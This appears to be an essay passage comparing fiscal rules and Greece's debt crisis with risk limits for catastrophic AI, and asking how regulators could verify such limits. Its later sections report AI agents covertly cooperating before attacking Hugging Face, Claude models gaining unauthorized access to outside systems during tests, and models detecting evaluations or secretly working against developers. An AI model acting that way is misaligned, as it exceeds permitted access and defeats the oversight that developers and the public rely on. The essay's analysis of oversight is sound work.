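Greece shows how much damage a fiscal overshoot can do. In October 2009 a new government revealed that official figures had understated the deficit for years. The 2009 deficit, earlier estimated at 7% of GDP, turned out to be 15.6%, more than five times the European limit. By April 2010 investors would no longer lend to Greece at a rate it could afford. In May the eurozone governments and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) agreed to lend it €110 billion, on condition that it tighten its budget by 11% of GDP over three years.

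The loans did not make the debt affordable, and in the spring of 2012 Greece asked its private creditors to take less than it owed them. According to *The Greek Debt Restructuring* (Zettelmeyer, Trebesch and Gulati, 2013), creditors received, for every €100 of old bonds, €15 in short-term notes from the eurozone's rescue fund, €31.50 in new Greek bonds maturing between 2023 and 2042, and a security that would pay out if the economy grew faster than a set path. Parliament changed the law so that a two-thirds majority could bind every holder of bonds issued under Greek law. The exchange covered 96.9% of the eligible debt and cut its face value by about €107 billion.

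Zettelmeyer and colleagues calculate that creditors lost between 59% and 65% on average, less than the 75% that newspapers reported at the time. Holders of bonds due within a year lost 75% or more, while holders of bonds maturing after 2025 lost less than half. Greece gained relief worth about 50% of its 2012 GDP, even after it paid to rescue the Greek banks that had held many of the bonds. It could have gained more by acting sooner, because it kept repaying maturing bonds in full during the negotiations.

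The harm to the Greek public was far greater than bondholders' percentage losses suggest. *The Greek crisis* (Gourinchas, Philippon and Vayanos, 2016) reports that real income per head fell every year from 2007 to 2013, by 26% in total. Their longer study, *The Analytics of the Greek Crisis* (2016), compares Greece with countries that had suffered debt crises, lending busts or sudden stops in foreign lending since 1980, and finds that almost none had such a deep and lasting fall in output. Unemployment reached 27.9% in July 2013, according to *Greece and the Euro* (Alogoskoufis, 2019). Much of the decline came before the 2012 debt exchange, so the default can't have caused all of it. The global financial crisis, the loss of foreign credit and the budget cuts all contributed, and economists still disagree about how much each did.

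Greece has since recovered a good deal. The IMF's *Greece 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026) puts income per head at 92% of its level before the global financial crisis. Public debt fell from 210% of GDP in 2020 to 146.6% in 2025, and the extra interest that investors demand for holding Greek bonds is back to its pre-crisis level. The government is also repaying some of its rescue loans ahead of schedule. Naftemporiki's *Greece accelerates debt repayments* (2026) reports a payment of €6.94 billion in June, out of €26.3 billion still outstanding under one loan facility.

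That is a remarkable turnaround for a country that carried out the largest debt restructuring on record, but it is incomplete. Income per head is still more than 15% below its pre-crisis path, according to the IMF, though unsustainable borrowing had raised that path. Papadimitriou, Yajima and Zezza (2026), in *Greece*, are more sceptical of the official success story. They find that real GDP per head fell from 66% of the euro-area average in 2006 to 56% in 2025, and that 27.5% of the population was in or near poverty or social exclusion. They expect growth to fade and the economy to be shrinking by 2029.

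Greece's debt is also about as large, relative to its economy, as it was in early 2011, when the IMF could not confidently call it sustainable. Greece can carry it now largely because most of it is long-term, low-interest loans from other European governments and their rescue funds. Its recovery therefore depended on solvent neighbours willing to lend.

### Who pays for a default

Sovereign defaults are common. *The Aftermath of Sovereign Debt Crises*, by Esteves, Kenny and Lennard, cites earlier research showing that sovereign countries spent 18% of their time in default between 1820 and 2012. Because governments have defaulted so often and survived, economists can measure what usually follows.

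*The Social Costs of Sovereign Default* (2024), by Farah-Yacoub, Graf von Luckner and Reinhart, is the largest study of the harm that defaults do to people. It covers 221 defaults on private foreign creditors between 1815 and 2020. To estimate how each country would have fared without defaulting, the economists compared it with a weighted average of similar countries in the same region that did not default. They chose the weights so that the average matched the defaulting country in the years before the crisis, then measured how far the two diverged afterward. They left out defaults that coincided with wars.

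Three years after a default, income per head was 8.5% lower than in the comparison group. After ten years the gap had grown to nearly 20%. Defaulting countries did return to their old income, usually by the fourth year, but they then grew about one percentage point a year more slowly than the others. The study also found lasting differences in health and poverty:

| Ten years after a default | Compared with similar countries that did not default |
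|---|---|
| Income per head | Nearly 20% lower |
| Infant deaths | 5 more per 1,000 births |
| Life expectancy | 1.1 years shorter |
| Households in poverty | About 10% more |

In a country with 100,000 births a year, five more deaths per 1,000 would mean 500 more infant deaths in the tenth year alone. Infant mortality keeps falling after a default, but more slowly than elsewhere, so these deaths don't appear as a sudden spike. The average includes poor countries and periods when many more infants died, so it doesn't apply directly to a rich country today.

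It is less clear how much of the damage the default itself causes. Recessions can cause defaults as well as result from them, so a simple comparison may include losses from a slump that was already under way. Esteves and colleagues used financial newspapers and official reports on 174 defaults between 1870 and 2010 to identify those that had little to do with the domestic economy, such as when a new government refused on ideological grounds to honour its predecessor's debts. These defaults cost 1.6% of GDP at first and 3.2% after two years, and output was back to its earlier level after five. Farah-Yacoub and colleagues, however, find that most of the loss they measure comes during or after the default, and that starting the comparison earlier does not remove it.

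The narrative method is better at separating cause from effect, which is a reason to doubt that default alone makes a country 20% poorer. But it measures only output, so the health figures haven't been checked as carefully. They are best read as the effects of a whole debt crisis rather than of default alone.

Greek health data also show real harm whose cause is uncertain. *Medium-term impact of the economic crisis on mortality* (Filippidis, Gerovasili et al., 2017) found that suicides and infant deaths rose during the crisis relative to their earlier trends. A study cited in *Suicide rates in Crete, Greece during the economic crisis* put the rise in suicides at 35% between 2010 and 2012. *Trends of Mortality in Greece* (Vardakas, Kyriakidou et al., 2019) reports that deaths rose from 9.76 per 1,000 people in 2009 to 11.16 in 2015, but that mortality adjusted for the ageing of the population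 kept falling until 2014. The crisis probably killed some people whom a better-run government would have saved, though far fewer than the rise in the raw death rate suggests.

A fiscal overshoot can therefore do permanent harm to individuals, but the state survives, along with its courts, its schools and enough of its people to decide what to do differently.

### AI disasters, from repairable to permanent

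By that standard, many of the AI disasters that lawmakers have in mind are repairable. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one in which an advanced model could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 people, and later amendments changed it to match California's.

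These thresholds are low compared with the losses in a sovereign default. Greece's creditors gave up more than $100 billion in face value, against a threshold of $1 billion, and the earlier illustration involved 500 infant deaths, against a threshold of 50. After an AI disaster near the legal threshold, investigators could find out what went wrong, courts could award damages and a legislature could tighten the rules. The deaths could not be reversed, and a developer with too few assets might pay only part of the damages. But a society can learn from each such disaster, much as it does from air crashes.

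However, the thresholds have no upper limit, so the same definition covers a $1.1 billion theft and a model that escapes control and kills everyone. A risk budget that used this definition would add the two together as if they were interchangeable.

Suppose a developer exceeds its annual risk limit by 1.5 percentage points. If the disaster would do $1 billion of damage, the expected cost of the overshoot is $15 million, which a regulator could charge as a fee. If the disaster is extinction, the expected toll among the 8 billion people now alive is 120 million deaths, which no fee could compensate for.

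Repairable disasters can also happen more than once. At a hazard of 1% a month for ten years, as in the earlier example, a repairable disaster that costs $1 billion would happen 1.2 times on average. The expected damage would be $1.2 billion, which people could insure against or save for. A disaster that permanently ends human control can happen only once, and nobody could apply what they learned from it afterwards.

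Some disasters fall between these extremes. An engineered pandemic, for example, might kill tens of millions of people and still leave a society able to recover. The Black Death killed a third or more of Europe's people, and the population took about two centuries to return to its earlier size. Eventual recovery doesn't make such a loss tolerable, so a risk budget for disasters of this size would still have to be very small.

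Permanent loss of control is irreversible in the same way as extinction, even if people stay alive, because they could no longer correct the mistake. It is hard to recognise in advance, though, and some companies might regain control even after the early markers of takeover that the AI Futures Project favours. A budget that uses an early marker would therefore count some recoverable failures, which seems better than waiting until recovery has become impossible.

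In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers and governments set limits to prevent severe harm instead of responding to it later, with a margin of safety because the estimates are uncertain. The harms they cover range from biological weapons to large-scale discrimination and economic loss. Prevention is usually better than repair for all of these, but relying on it almost entirely is justified only where repair is impossible. A regulator who did so for every harm on the list would have little attention left for the few that are permanent. Their advice to match the acceptable likelihood of an outcome to its severity is more useful here, because it allows very different limits for different harms.

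A carbon budget is a middle case because an overshoot is only partly reversible. The budget is the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given level. People who exceed it can later remove the excess from the air, much as a government can repay debt, but the amounts are large. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in its 2023 synthesis report that reversing a tenth of a degree of warming would take about 220 billion tonnes of net removals, or more than five years of emissions at the current rate. Even after that cooling, extinct species would not return, and the sea would stay higher for centuries.

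### The value of waiting

The standard economic argument for taking extra care over permanent harm is that waiting keeps a choice open, which is valuable if better information is coming. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* the same year. For example, a builder who owns a wild valley can still build next year if he waits. If he builds now and people later discover that the valley was worth more as it was, he can't restore it.

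Suppose a company has a new model that is safe with probability 0.9. Deploying a safe model brings a benefit of 10. The company could also wait a year, at a cost of 2, and find out for certain whether the model is safe. If the model is dangerous but the company can withdraw it quickly, the bad case costs 10. Deploying now is then worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.

Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, since the company will deploy only if the model proves safe. The company should go ahead.

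Now suppose nobody can withdraw a dangerous model, so the harm continues and the bad case costs 80. Deploying now is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 1,

while waiting is still worth 7. A company that only asked whether deployment was better than abandoning the model would deploy in both cases, because 1 is more than nothing. It would overlook the better choice of deploying later.

The size of the benefit does not affect the comparison, because a company that waits still gets the benefit if the model is safe. Waiting is better when the expected harm it avoids, which is 0.1 times the harm in the bad case, exceeds the loss from waiting. With these numbers, that happens when the harm in the bad case is greater than 20.

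A company may weigh the options differently from society. If it is judgment-proof and would never have to pay more than 10, deploying is worth 8 to it and waiting is worth 7, even when the true cost is 80. It would be just as willing to deploy a model it can't withdraw as one it can. The value of waiting goes to the public, which is a good reason for a regulator to decide when the company may proceed.

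The argument also depends on the company learning something during the delay. If the year revealed nothing, the company would be in the same position but 2 worse off, so waiting would be worth −1. If an imperfect test never raises a false alarm and catches a dangerous model with probability *q*, waiting is worth 8*q* − 1, which beats immediate deployment only if *q* is above 25%. Delay is therefore worthwhile when someone uses the time to test the model or make it safer, and when a dangerous model would fail the tests.

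### The case for treating ruin separately

In this example, a large enough benefit could still justify risking permanent harm if waiting were impossible. Nassim Taleb and four co-authors reject that kind of trade in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works for local harms but not for ruin, by which they mean irreversible harm that spreads through a whole system.

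Suppose a bet doubles a gambler's money 99 times out of 100 and otherwise takes everything she has. Each bet is excellent on average, but her chance of having any money left is 0.99^100, or about 37%, after 100 bets and about 0.004% after 1,000. The average across many such gamblers stays high only because the few who never lose become extremely rich, which doesn't help those who go bankrupt. Humanity is like a single gambler, so Taleb and his co-authors conclude that no benefit can justify repeated exposure to ruin, and that anyone who proposes such an exposure must first show it to be safe. Applied to AI, this would rule out any risk limit that is repeatedly renewed, however strict.

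Critics have raised several objections to the argument. Taleb and his co-authors applied it to genetically modified crops, which they thought could spread harm across the whole food system, but left small-scale nuclear power to ordinary risk management. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops on sale were riskier to human health than conventional ones. No evidence could prove that the risk of ruin is zero, but if an unproven possibility is enough for a ban, almost any new technology could be banned.

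The philosopher Neil Manson raised a related problem in *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002). If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to forbid an action, it is also enough to forbid the precaution, because someone can usually imagine the precaution leading to a catastrophe too. For example, a ban on advanced AI might leave humanity without a tool it needed to stop a pandemic. To choose between the two, a regulator still has to estimate which catastrophe is more likely.

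The mathematics also assumes that the danger doesn't shrink fast enough. In Toby Ord's earlier example, a risk that falls by a tenth each century can leave a good chance of surviving for ever. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, similarly rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern the technology. He is right that the probability isn't fixed. But a developer who expects his own choices to reduce the risk has an interest in believing that they will, and the gambler's arithmetic still applies to whatever risk remains.

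The objections are strong against a ban on every conceivable path to ruin, but weaker against the more modest conclusion that ruin needs its own limit. A regulator who accepts that some risk is unavoidable can still refuse to let a company offset a higher chance of extinction with larger profits or fewer cyberattacks.

### Delay can be permanent too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts that irreversible harm deserves special attention, but he points out in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that taking a precaution can cause it, just as failing to take one can. The money spent on a precaution may be gone for good, and so may the opportunities it closed off. For AI, the clearest example is medicine. If a precaution delays a cure, patients who die waiting for it suffer a loss as permanent as any that a dangerous model could inflict on them.

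About 60 million people die each year. Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and that a risk limit delays it by one year. The delay costs about 6 million lives. Set against the 8 billion people now alive, it still saves lives on average if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

6 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.075%.

Even if AI could prevent every death, the break-even point would be only 0.75%. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, regulation lowers the chance of takeover by 35 percentage points. People who give weight to future generations will accept much longer delays. Nick Bostrom calculated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that a utilitarian who counts possible future people equally would accept a delay of more than 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point.

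The same calculation gives a very different result for a repairable disaster. A year's delay that leads to 6 million deaths would be a terrible way to avoid a small chance of an incident that kills 51 people. Strict limits on research that is prone to delay are therefore much easier to defend for permanent harms than for all harms that meet the legal definition of catastrophic.

Losing the lead in AI is harder to weigh than delaying a cure, because the loss could be permanent for everyone. Amodei argues that pausing AI is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. He also thinks that developers should slow down now. If an authoritarian state used AI to make its power impossible to challenge, the result might be as hard to reverse as a takeover by AI itself.

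This possibility can overturn the earlier case for waiting. Suppose that, with probability *r*, the year's delay lets a rival get ahead and cause a permanent loss of 80. Waiting is then worth

(1 − *r*) × 9 − 80*r* − 2 = 7 − 89*r*,

where 9 is the expected benefit of deploying only a safe model. Once *r* exceeds about 6.7%, the company does better to deploy at once, despite its 10% chance of disaster. A modest change in how people judge the rival is enough to reverse the decision, and companies that want to move fast have every reason to judge the rival a serious threat.

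The AI Futures Project would write this concern into the limit. It suggests setting the American risk target at a level the United States could reach alone while staying ahead of China, then tightening it if China adopts similar rules and relaxing it if China speeds up. A country could then run more risk because its rival was doing so, whereas European governments do not gain the right to a larger deficit when a neighbour borrows more. If China followed the same rule, each country's acceleration would loosen the other's limit.

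## How would anyone know that the limit had been exceeded?

Tightening or relaxing a limit is pointless unless someone can tell whether developers are keeping to it. Fiscal rules have this problem too, because governments sometimes misreport what they borrow. But an auditor can recalculate a deficit by adding up the payments made and owed, whereas a probability of catastrophe has no such components to add up, even after the period has ended.

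### How Greece's 2009 deficit quadrupled

In the spring of 2009 the Greek government told Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, that it planned a deficit of 3.7% of GDP for that year. The figure then rose three times in 20 months:

| Date | 2009 deficit (% of GDP) | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | 3.7 | The Greek government's plan |
| October 2009 | 12.5 | The newly elected government |
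| April 2010 | 13.6 | Eurostat's first published figure |
| November 2010 | 15.4 | An independent Greek statistical authority, with Eurostat's approval |

Later revisions brought Greece's 2009 deficit to 15.6%. Part of the first increase was a legitimate change in the forecast, since the year was not yet over. The European Commission's *Report on Greek Government Deficit and Debt Statistics* (2010) attributes that increase to the economic crisis, overspending in an election year and accounting decisions. The 2008 deficit is a fairer test of the bookkeeping, because that year had ended and Eurostat had already accepted the Greek figure of 5.0%. Six months later, the government raised that figure to 7.7%.

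The Commission found that the national statistics office was not independent of the finance ministry, and that officials had passed on some figures only by telephone. Eurostat had visited ten times since 2004 and formally questioned the data five times. But it had no power to audit the accounts, and EU rules assumed that governments would report in good faith.

The bailout gave Eurostat more leverage. Capital FM (2010) reported that Greece had to let the agency review its accounts as part of the deal. Papamiltiadou reported from Athens that the inspectors looked at what the state owed to hospitals, indebted public utilities and social security funds. In October 2010 Eurostat's *Second notification of government deficit and debt figures for 2009* (2010) gave deficits for 26 countries but not for Greece. The Greek figure followed in November, and the Eurogroup (2010), made up of the eurozone's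 finance ministers, acknowledged the "substantial revision". City A.M.'s *Greece's 2009 deficit is revised up for third time* noted that the revision also raised the 2009 debt from 115% of GDP to 126.8%.

The correction took more than a year and required a financial crisis, but it was possible because there were records of the spending. A medical supplier waiting for payment has good reason to keep the invoice. Even a rule that uses the cyclically adjusted deficit, which economists have to estimate, starts from recorded payments.

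The recount also let people judge an old promise against better figures. Greece had promised to cut its deficit from 13.6% of GDP to 8.1% in 2010, a reduction of 5.5 points. With the starting figure corrected to 15.4%, it now expected a reduction of 6 points, to 9.4%. It would miss the promised level but exceed the promised reduction. People could use the same figures and still disagree about which mattered more.

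### What a clean record proves

Suppose a company must keep its hazard of irreversible AI takeover at or below 1% a month, and 18 months pass without a takeover. If the hazard was 1%, the chance of such a record was

0.99^18 ≈ 0.83.

If the company was running three times the permitted risk, the chance was

0.97^18 ≈ 0.58.

The clean record is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely if the company complied as if it exceeded the limit. A regulator who first thought compliance and a breach equally likely would now put the probability of compliance at about 59%, which is hardly enough to justify either fining the company or declaring it compliant.

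Waiting longer doesn't help much. It would take 147 months without a catastrophe, or more than twelve years, for the record to favour 1% over 3% by 20 to 1. In that time, a company that never broke the limit would have about a 77% chance of causing the catastrophe. The 18 months don't rule out much higher risks either, since a company running a risk of 15% a month would have about one chance in twenty of getting through them.

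The evidence may be weaker still for human extinction, because people can only observe a record in which humanity has survived. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that survivors therefore tend to underestimate such dangers, though other philosophers reject the inference.

A takeover wouldn't prove that the company had exceeded the limit. The chance of one within 18 months is about 17% at the permitted hazard and 42% at three times that level, so a takeover in that period would favour the higher hazard by about two and a half to one. The company could still attribute it to bad luck, and might be right.

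A limit on the risk of repairable disasters is easier to check because such disasters can recur. Three companies that each ran a 1% monthly risk of a billion-dollar accident would cause an average of 3.6 accidents in ten years. At 3%, they would cause an average of 10.8. Ten accidents would be about 44 times as likely at the higher risk as at the lower one, so a regulator who saw ten could act with some confidence. Regulators could not collect such a count for permanent loss of control, because it could happen only once.

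This undermines punishment after the fact. In the economic model of fiscal rules described earlier, the penalty ψ(*d* − *d\**) rises with the amount of excess debt. A regulator who can't observe excess risk can't penalize it this way. A developer that runs a 3% risk each month and gets lucky has the same record as one that stayed within the limit, and probably has a better model to sell because it moved faster.

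### Asking experts

If nobody can determine the hazard from the past record, a regulator can ask experts to estimate it. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) treats catastrophic risk as something assessors must infer from indicators, such as a model's test results. A good inference should be valid, meaning it reflects the real risk, and reliable, meaning different assessors reach similar answers. Reliability is easier to check than validity, which nobody can check directly, and the published estimates differ widely between assessors.

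*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) reports on a forecasting tournament held in 2022. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. The participants had months to debate and incentives to persuade one another, but the two groups ended about as far apart as they began.

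Survey estimates of the risk can also depend on how the question is worded. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5%. They asked other researchers how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more probable.

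These figures are old by the standards of AI, and a regulator's assessors would have an easier task in some ways, because they would see the same internal data and judge one company over one month instead of the whole species over a century. That should narrow the disagreement, though perhaps not by much. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can confidently limit the risk even over a period of months, because nobody knows whether self-improving AI will suddenly become powerful enough to overwhelm a state. Even within the AI Futures Project, members' median dates for AI that fully automates coding range from 2027 to 2030.

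When estimates differ this much, the official who combines them could decide whether a company complied by choosing the weights, even before the assessors had looked at it. Suppose one assessor puts a company's monthly risk at 0.4% and another puts it at 3.2%, an eightfold gap like the one in the tournament. The weighted average stays below 1% only if the more worried assessor has less than about 21% of the weight.

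Kasirzadeh also warns that models that are each below a danger threshold could exceed it together. Assessors who study one company at a time could all agree and still miss this.

### Counting near misses

Investigators can at least count the times a model did something dangerous without causing a catastrophe. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a supposedly secure internal environment attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the agents had been communicating and collaborating before the attack.

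Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January, only after coming across more transcripts in August while gathering material to share with METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

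That search resembles the Greek recount because a more thorough look at existing transcripts corrected the first total. But a deficit is a total, so a recount can measure it directly, while a count of incidents is only evidence of the hazard.

Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Accident Sequence Precursor programme has examined faults at nuclear power plants and estimated how likely each was to lead to reactor core damage, given what had already failed. The estimates depend on detailed models of how a plant's remaining defences could fail, and nobody has a comparable model of how an AI system would escape human control. If each of Anthropic's four incidents had a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to catastrophe, together they carried a risk of about 0.4%, but at one in 50 the combined risk would be about 8%. The evidence doesn't show which figure is closer, and both could be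 far too high.

A small number of incidents may also be poor evidence that the risk is low. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic in August, writes in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that the company's lack of an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack is "partly a matter of luck". The count also depends on how hard a company looks. Anthropic's published total might still be three if it had not been preparing transcripts for METR. A regulator who deducted a fixed amount from a company's risk budget for each reported incident would give companies a reason to search less.

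### METR's review of Anthropic

An outside reviewer can consider test results, incidents and safeguards together. The best recent example concerns Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low". The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company had rated this risk "very low" in February.

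METR published its assessment of that rating on 20 October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk had probably been low as of July. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train models to behave well. They described the company's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

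This conclusion is fairly reassuring, but the reasons for it are alarming. A model's limited ability protects people only until a more capable model arrives, and Anthropic and its rivals are working hard to build one. The doubt about detection is just as serious. Suppose Anthropic would reach a verdict of "low" 90% of the time when the risk was low and 65% of the time when it was high. That verdict would then favour low risk by about 1.4 to 1, which is no stronger evidence than the 18 months without a catastrophe.

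One reason the methods might fail is that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. In its March review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) gave this as its main disagreement with the company. In May METR (2026) found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated AI research was very low.

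The October review was also limited in scope. Jurkovic and colleagues call it relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company has since given a METR team access similar to an employee's.

Anthropic's report gives a regulator no number to compare with a cap. Its conclusions are in words, for example that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely" and that the resulting harm is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Suppose "somewhat likely" means 60%. If "very unlikely" means 1%, the chance of misalignment with unmitigated harm is 0.4%. If it means 5%, the chance is 2%. Those figures fall on either side of a 1% limit, and neither shows whether the model could cause a catastrophe or over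 what period.

Greater access did not remove the uncertainty. In November METR published a second assessment, based on extensive private data, of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That threshold concerns what models can do, which should be easier to observe than the probability of a catastrophe, yet nearly four months later well-informed outsiders still couldn't be sure whether the models had crossed it.

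Other people can't easily repeat METR's work either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Cotra, who works at METR, wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, partly so that outside scientists can tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones. That would be an improvement because readers could check the reasoning, but they still wouldn't know the true hazard to compare it with.

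Some critics doubt METR's independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Independence mattered in Greece, where statisticians who answered to the finance ministry produced figures that suited it. Replacing them with independent statisticians solved most of the problem because the invoices existed and could be found, but an independent assessor of AI risk would still face the same ambiguous evidence.

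### Counting computing power

Regulators can avoid part of this difficulty by limiting things that leave records. For example, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how the filters failed to run on some contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. When Anthropic discovered the gap, it revised an earlier risk rating, as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes. The company could establish for certain that the filters had been off, but it still had to judge how much danger this had caused.

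Computing power is a more useful quantity to limit, since developers need it for everything they do and can log how they use it. Gan lists what a regulator would have to observe under each of the proposals for slowing AI development. Companies would have ways round all of them, several of which the AI Futures Project describes itself:

| Rule | What the regulator must observe | How a company might evade it |
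|---|---|---|
| Use a minimum share of computing power to serve customers | What each part of the computing power is doing | Pay a "customer" to generate training data and send it back |
| Use a minimum share for published safety research | The same, and the published results | Label work that makes models stronger as safety research |
| Use only older models for AI research | Which models the researchers use | Disguise AI research as other work |
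| Keep the hazard below a ceiling | The hazard itself, as outside assessors judge it | Persuade or pressure the assessors |

The first three kinds of evasion are accounting tricks that resemble what happened in Greece, where spending went missing in hospitals and social security funds. An auditor with access to the logs could uncover such tricks years later. The AI Futures Project has a clever answer to mislabelled safety research, which is to make companies publish whatever they do with the computing power set aside for it. Any discovery that makes models stronger then goes to rivals as well, so a company gains little by cheating.

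How a company divides its computing power is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. Two companies could each devote 70% to customers, 25% to safety research and 5% to building stronger models, while one of them was running a model that secretly worked against its developers. According to Gan, rules that fix the use of computing power determine when stronger models arrive but let the risk vary with how much protection safety research produces, whereas a ceiling fixes the risk and lets the delay vary. The regulator has to choose between a rule that is easy to check and one that limits the risk itself.

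The AI Futures Project still prefers the ceiling in principle, despite its worries about company pressure and political abuse. A limit on computing power is harder to abuse, because it applies equally to every leading company and a government can't easily use it to punish just one. Officials could still take a bribe to ignore a violation, but investigators would have a better chance of catching them, because whether the computing power went where the company claimed is a matter of fact. The group also warns that a badly run system of risk assessment could crowd out rules that are harder to game.

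It still argues for judging risk, because a rule based on a fixed share of computing power gains most of its extra time early on, when models are relatively weak. Time is worth more later, when moving too fast is more dangerous and models can help more with safety research. A fixed share is also the wrong remedy in some emergencies. If a company catches its model trying to give the next model the wrong goals, the company should withdraw it, but a rule that only slows the company down gives it no reason to do so. An assessor could raise the company's risk estimate until it withdrew the model.

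That argument is persuasive if the assessors are good, but nobody can confirm that from results. The group would therefore introduce the simpler rules first and work towards a ceiling as the government and assessors gained experience. This seems the right order, because an inspector can use a company's own logs to show that it broke a computing rule, and a court can check them. If a company fails a risk assessment, however, it can always reply that the assessors are wrong, and events in the following month are unlikely to settle the dispute.

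## How do bond markets discipline governments, and how well?

A finance minister can dismiss a critical assessment, but the government still has to sell its bonds to investors who may believe the critics. If they do, they will charge more interest or refuse to lend. Nobody has to prove that the government broke a rule, and the government starts paying more long before any default. This pressure has made governments abandon budgets within weeks, but investors have also ignored dangerous borrowing for years and then panicked.

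### Why lenders watch for excess

An investor who lends a government €100 for a year at 4% interest can gain at most €4, however well the country does. If the government defaults and pays nothing back, she loses €100, as much as she earns in interest on 25 loans that are repaid. Because she has so little to gain if the government gambles, she has good reason to watch for signs that it is doing so.

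How much she charges depends on how likely she thinks a default is. Bayoumi, Goldstein and Woglom (1995), in *Do Credit Markets Discipline Sovereign Borrowers?*, assume that lenders care only about their average return and recover nothing after a default. If a safe loan pays interest *R* and the government repays with probability *P*, lenders will want an extra rate *s* such that

*P* × (1 + *R* + *s*) = 1 + *R*.

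When the safe rate is 3%, lenders need an extra 2.1 percentage points of interest to compensate for a 2% chance of default, and 11.4 points for a 10% chance. Actual premiums are smaller because creditors usually recover something, as Greece's creditors did.

A higher rate also makes the debt harder to service, which raises the chance of default and leads lenders to ask for a higher rate still. In the same model the extra rate is roughly

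(*x* + *cB*)/(1 − *kB*),

where *B* is the debt, *x* stands for other sources of risk, *c* is the direct effect of debt on risk, and *k* is the effect of the interest payments. As *B* approaches 1/*k*, the denominator approaches zero and the premium grows without limit. Beyond that point no interest rate is high enough, because each increase adds more risk than it pays for, and lenders stop lending.

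Investors trade existing bonds every day, so they can change their minds quickly. When they sell, bond prices fall and yields rise. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at the current price. The government then has to offer a similar yield on the next bonds it sells. Most governments can't wait for yields to fall, because they repay maturing bonds by selling new ones.

How quickly higher yields hurt a government depends on how much of its debt comes due each year. Suppose a government owes 100% of GDP and must refinance a fifth of it each year. If yields rise by two percentage points and stay there, its annual interest bill will be higher by 0.4% of GDP in the first year and by 2% in the fifth. If all the debt matured within a year, the government would face the full 2% in the first year. In either case, the government that borrowed pays the extra interest from its own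 budget, which leaves less money for the spending and tax cuts its ministers want.

### Evidence from American states

American states share a currency and a central bank but borrow in their own names, so they make a good test of market discipline. Their bond prices are hard to compare, because most state bonds rarely trade and their terms differ. Bayoumi and his co-authors therefore used a survey by the insurance company Chubb, which twice a year asked 20 to 25 bond traders how much interest each state should pay relative to New Jersey. In December 1989 the traders put California 0.14 percentage points below New Jersey and Louisiana 0.70 points above it.

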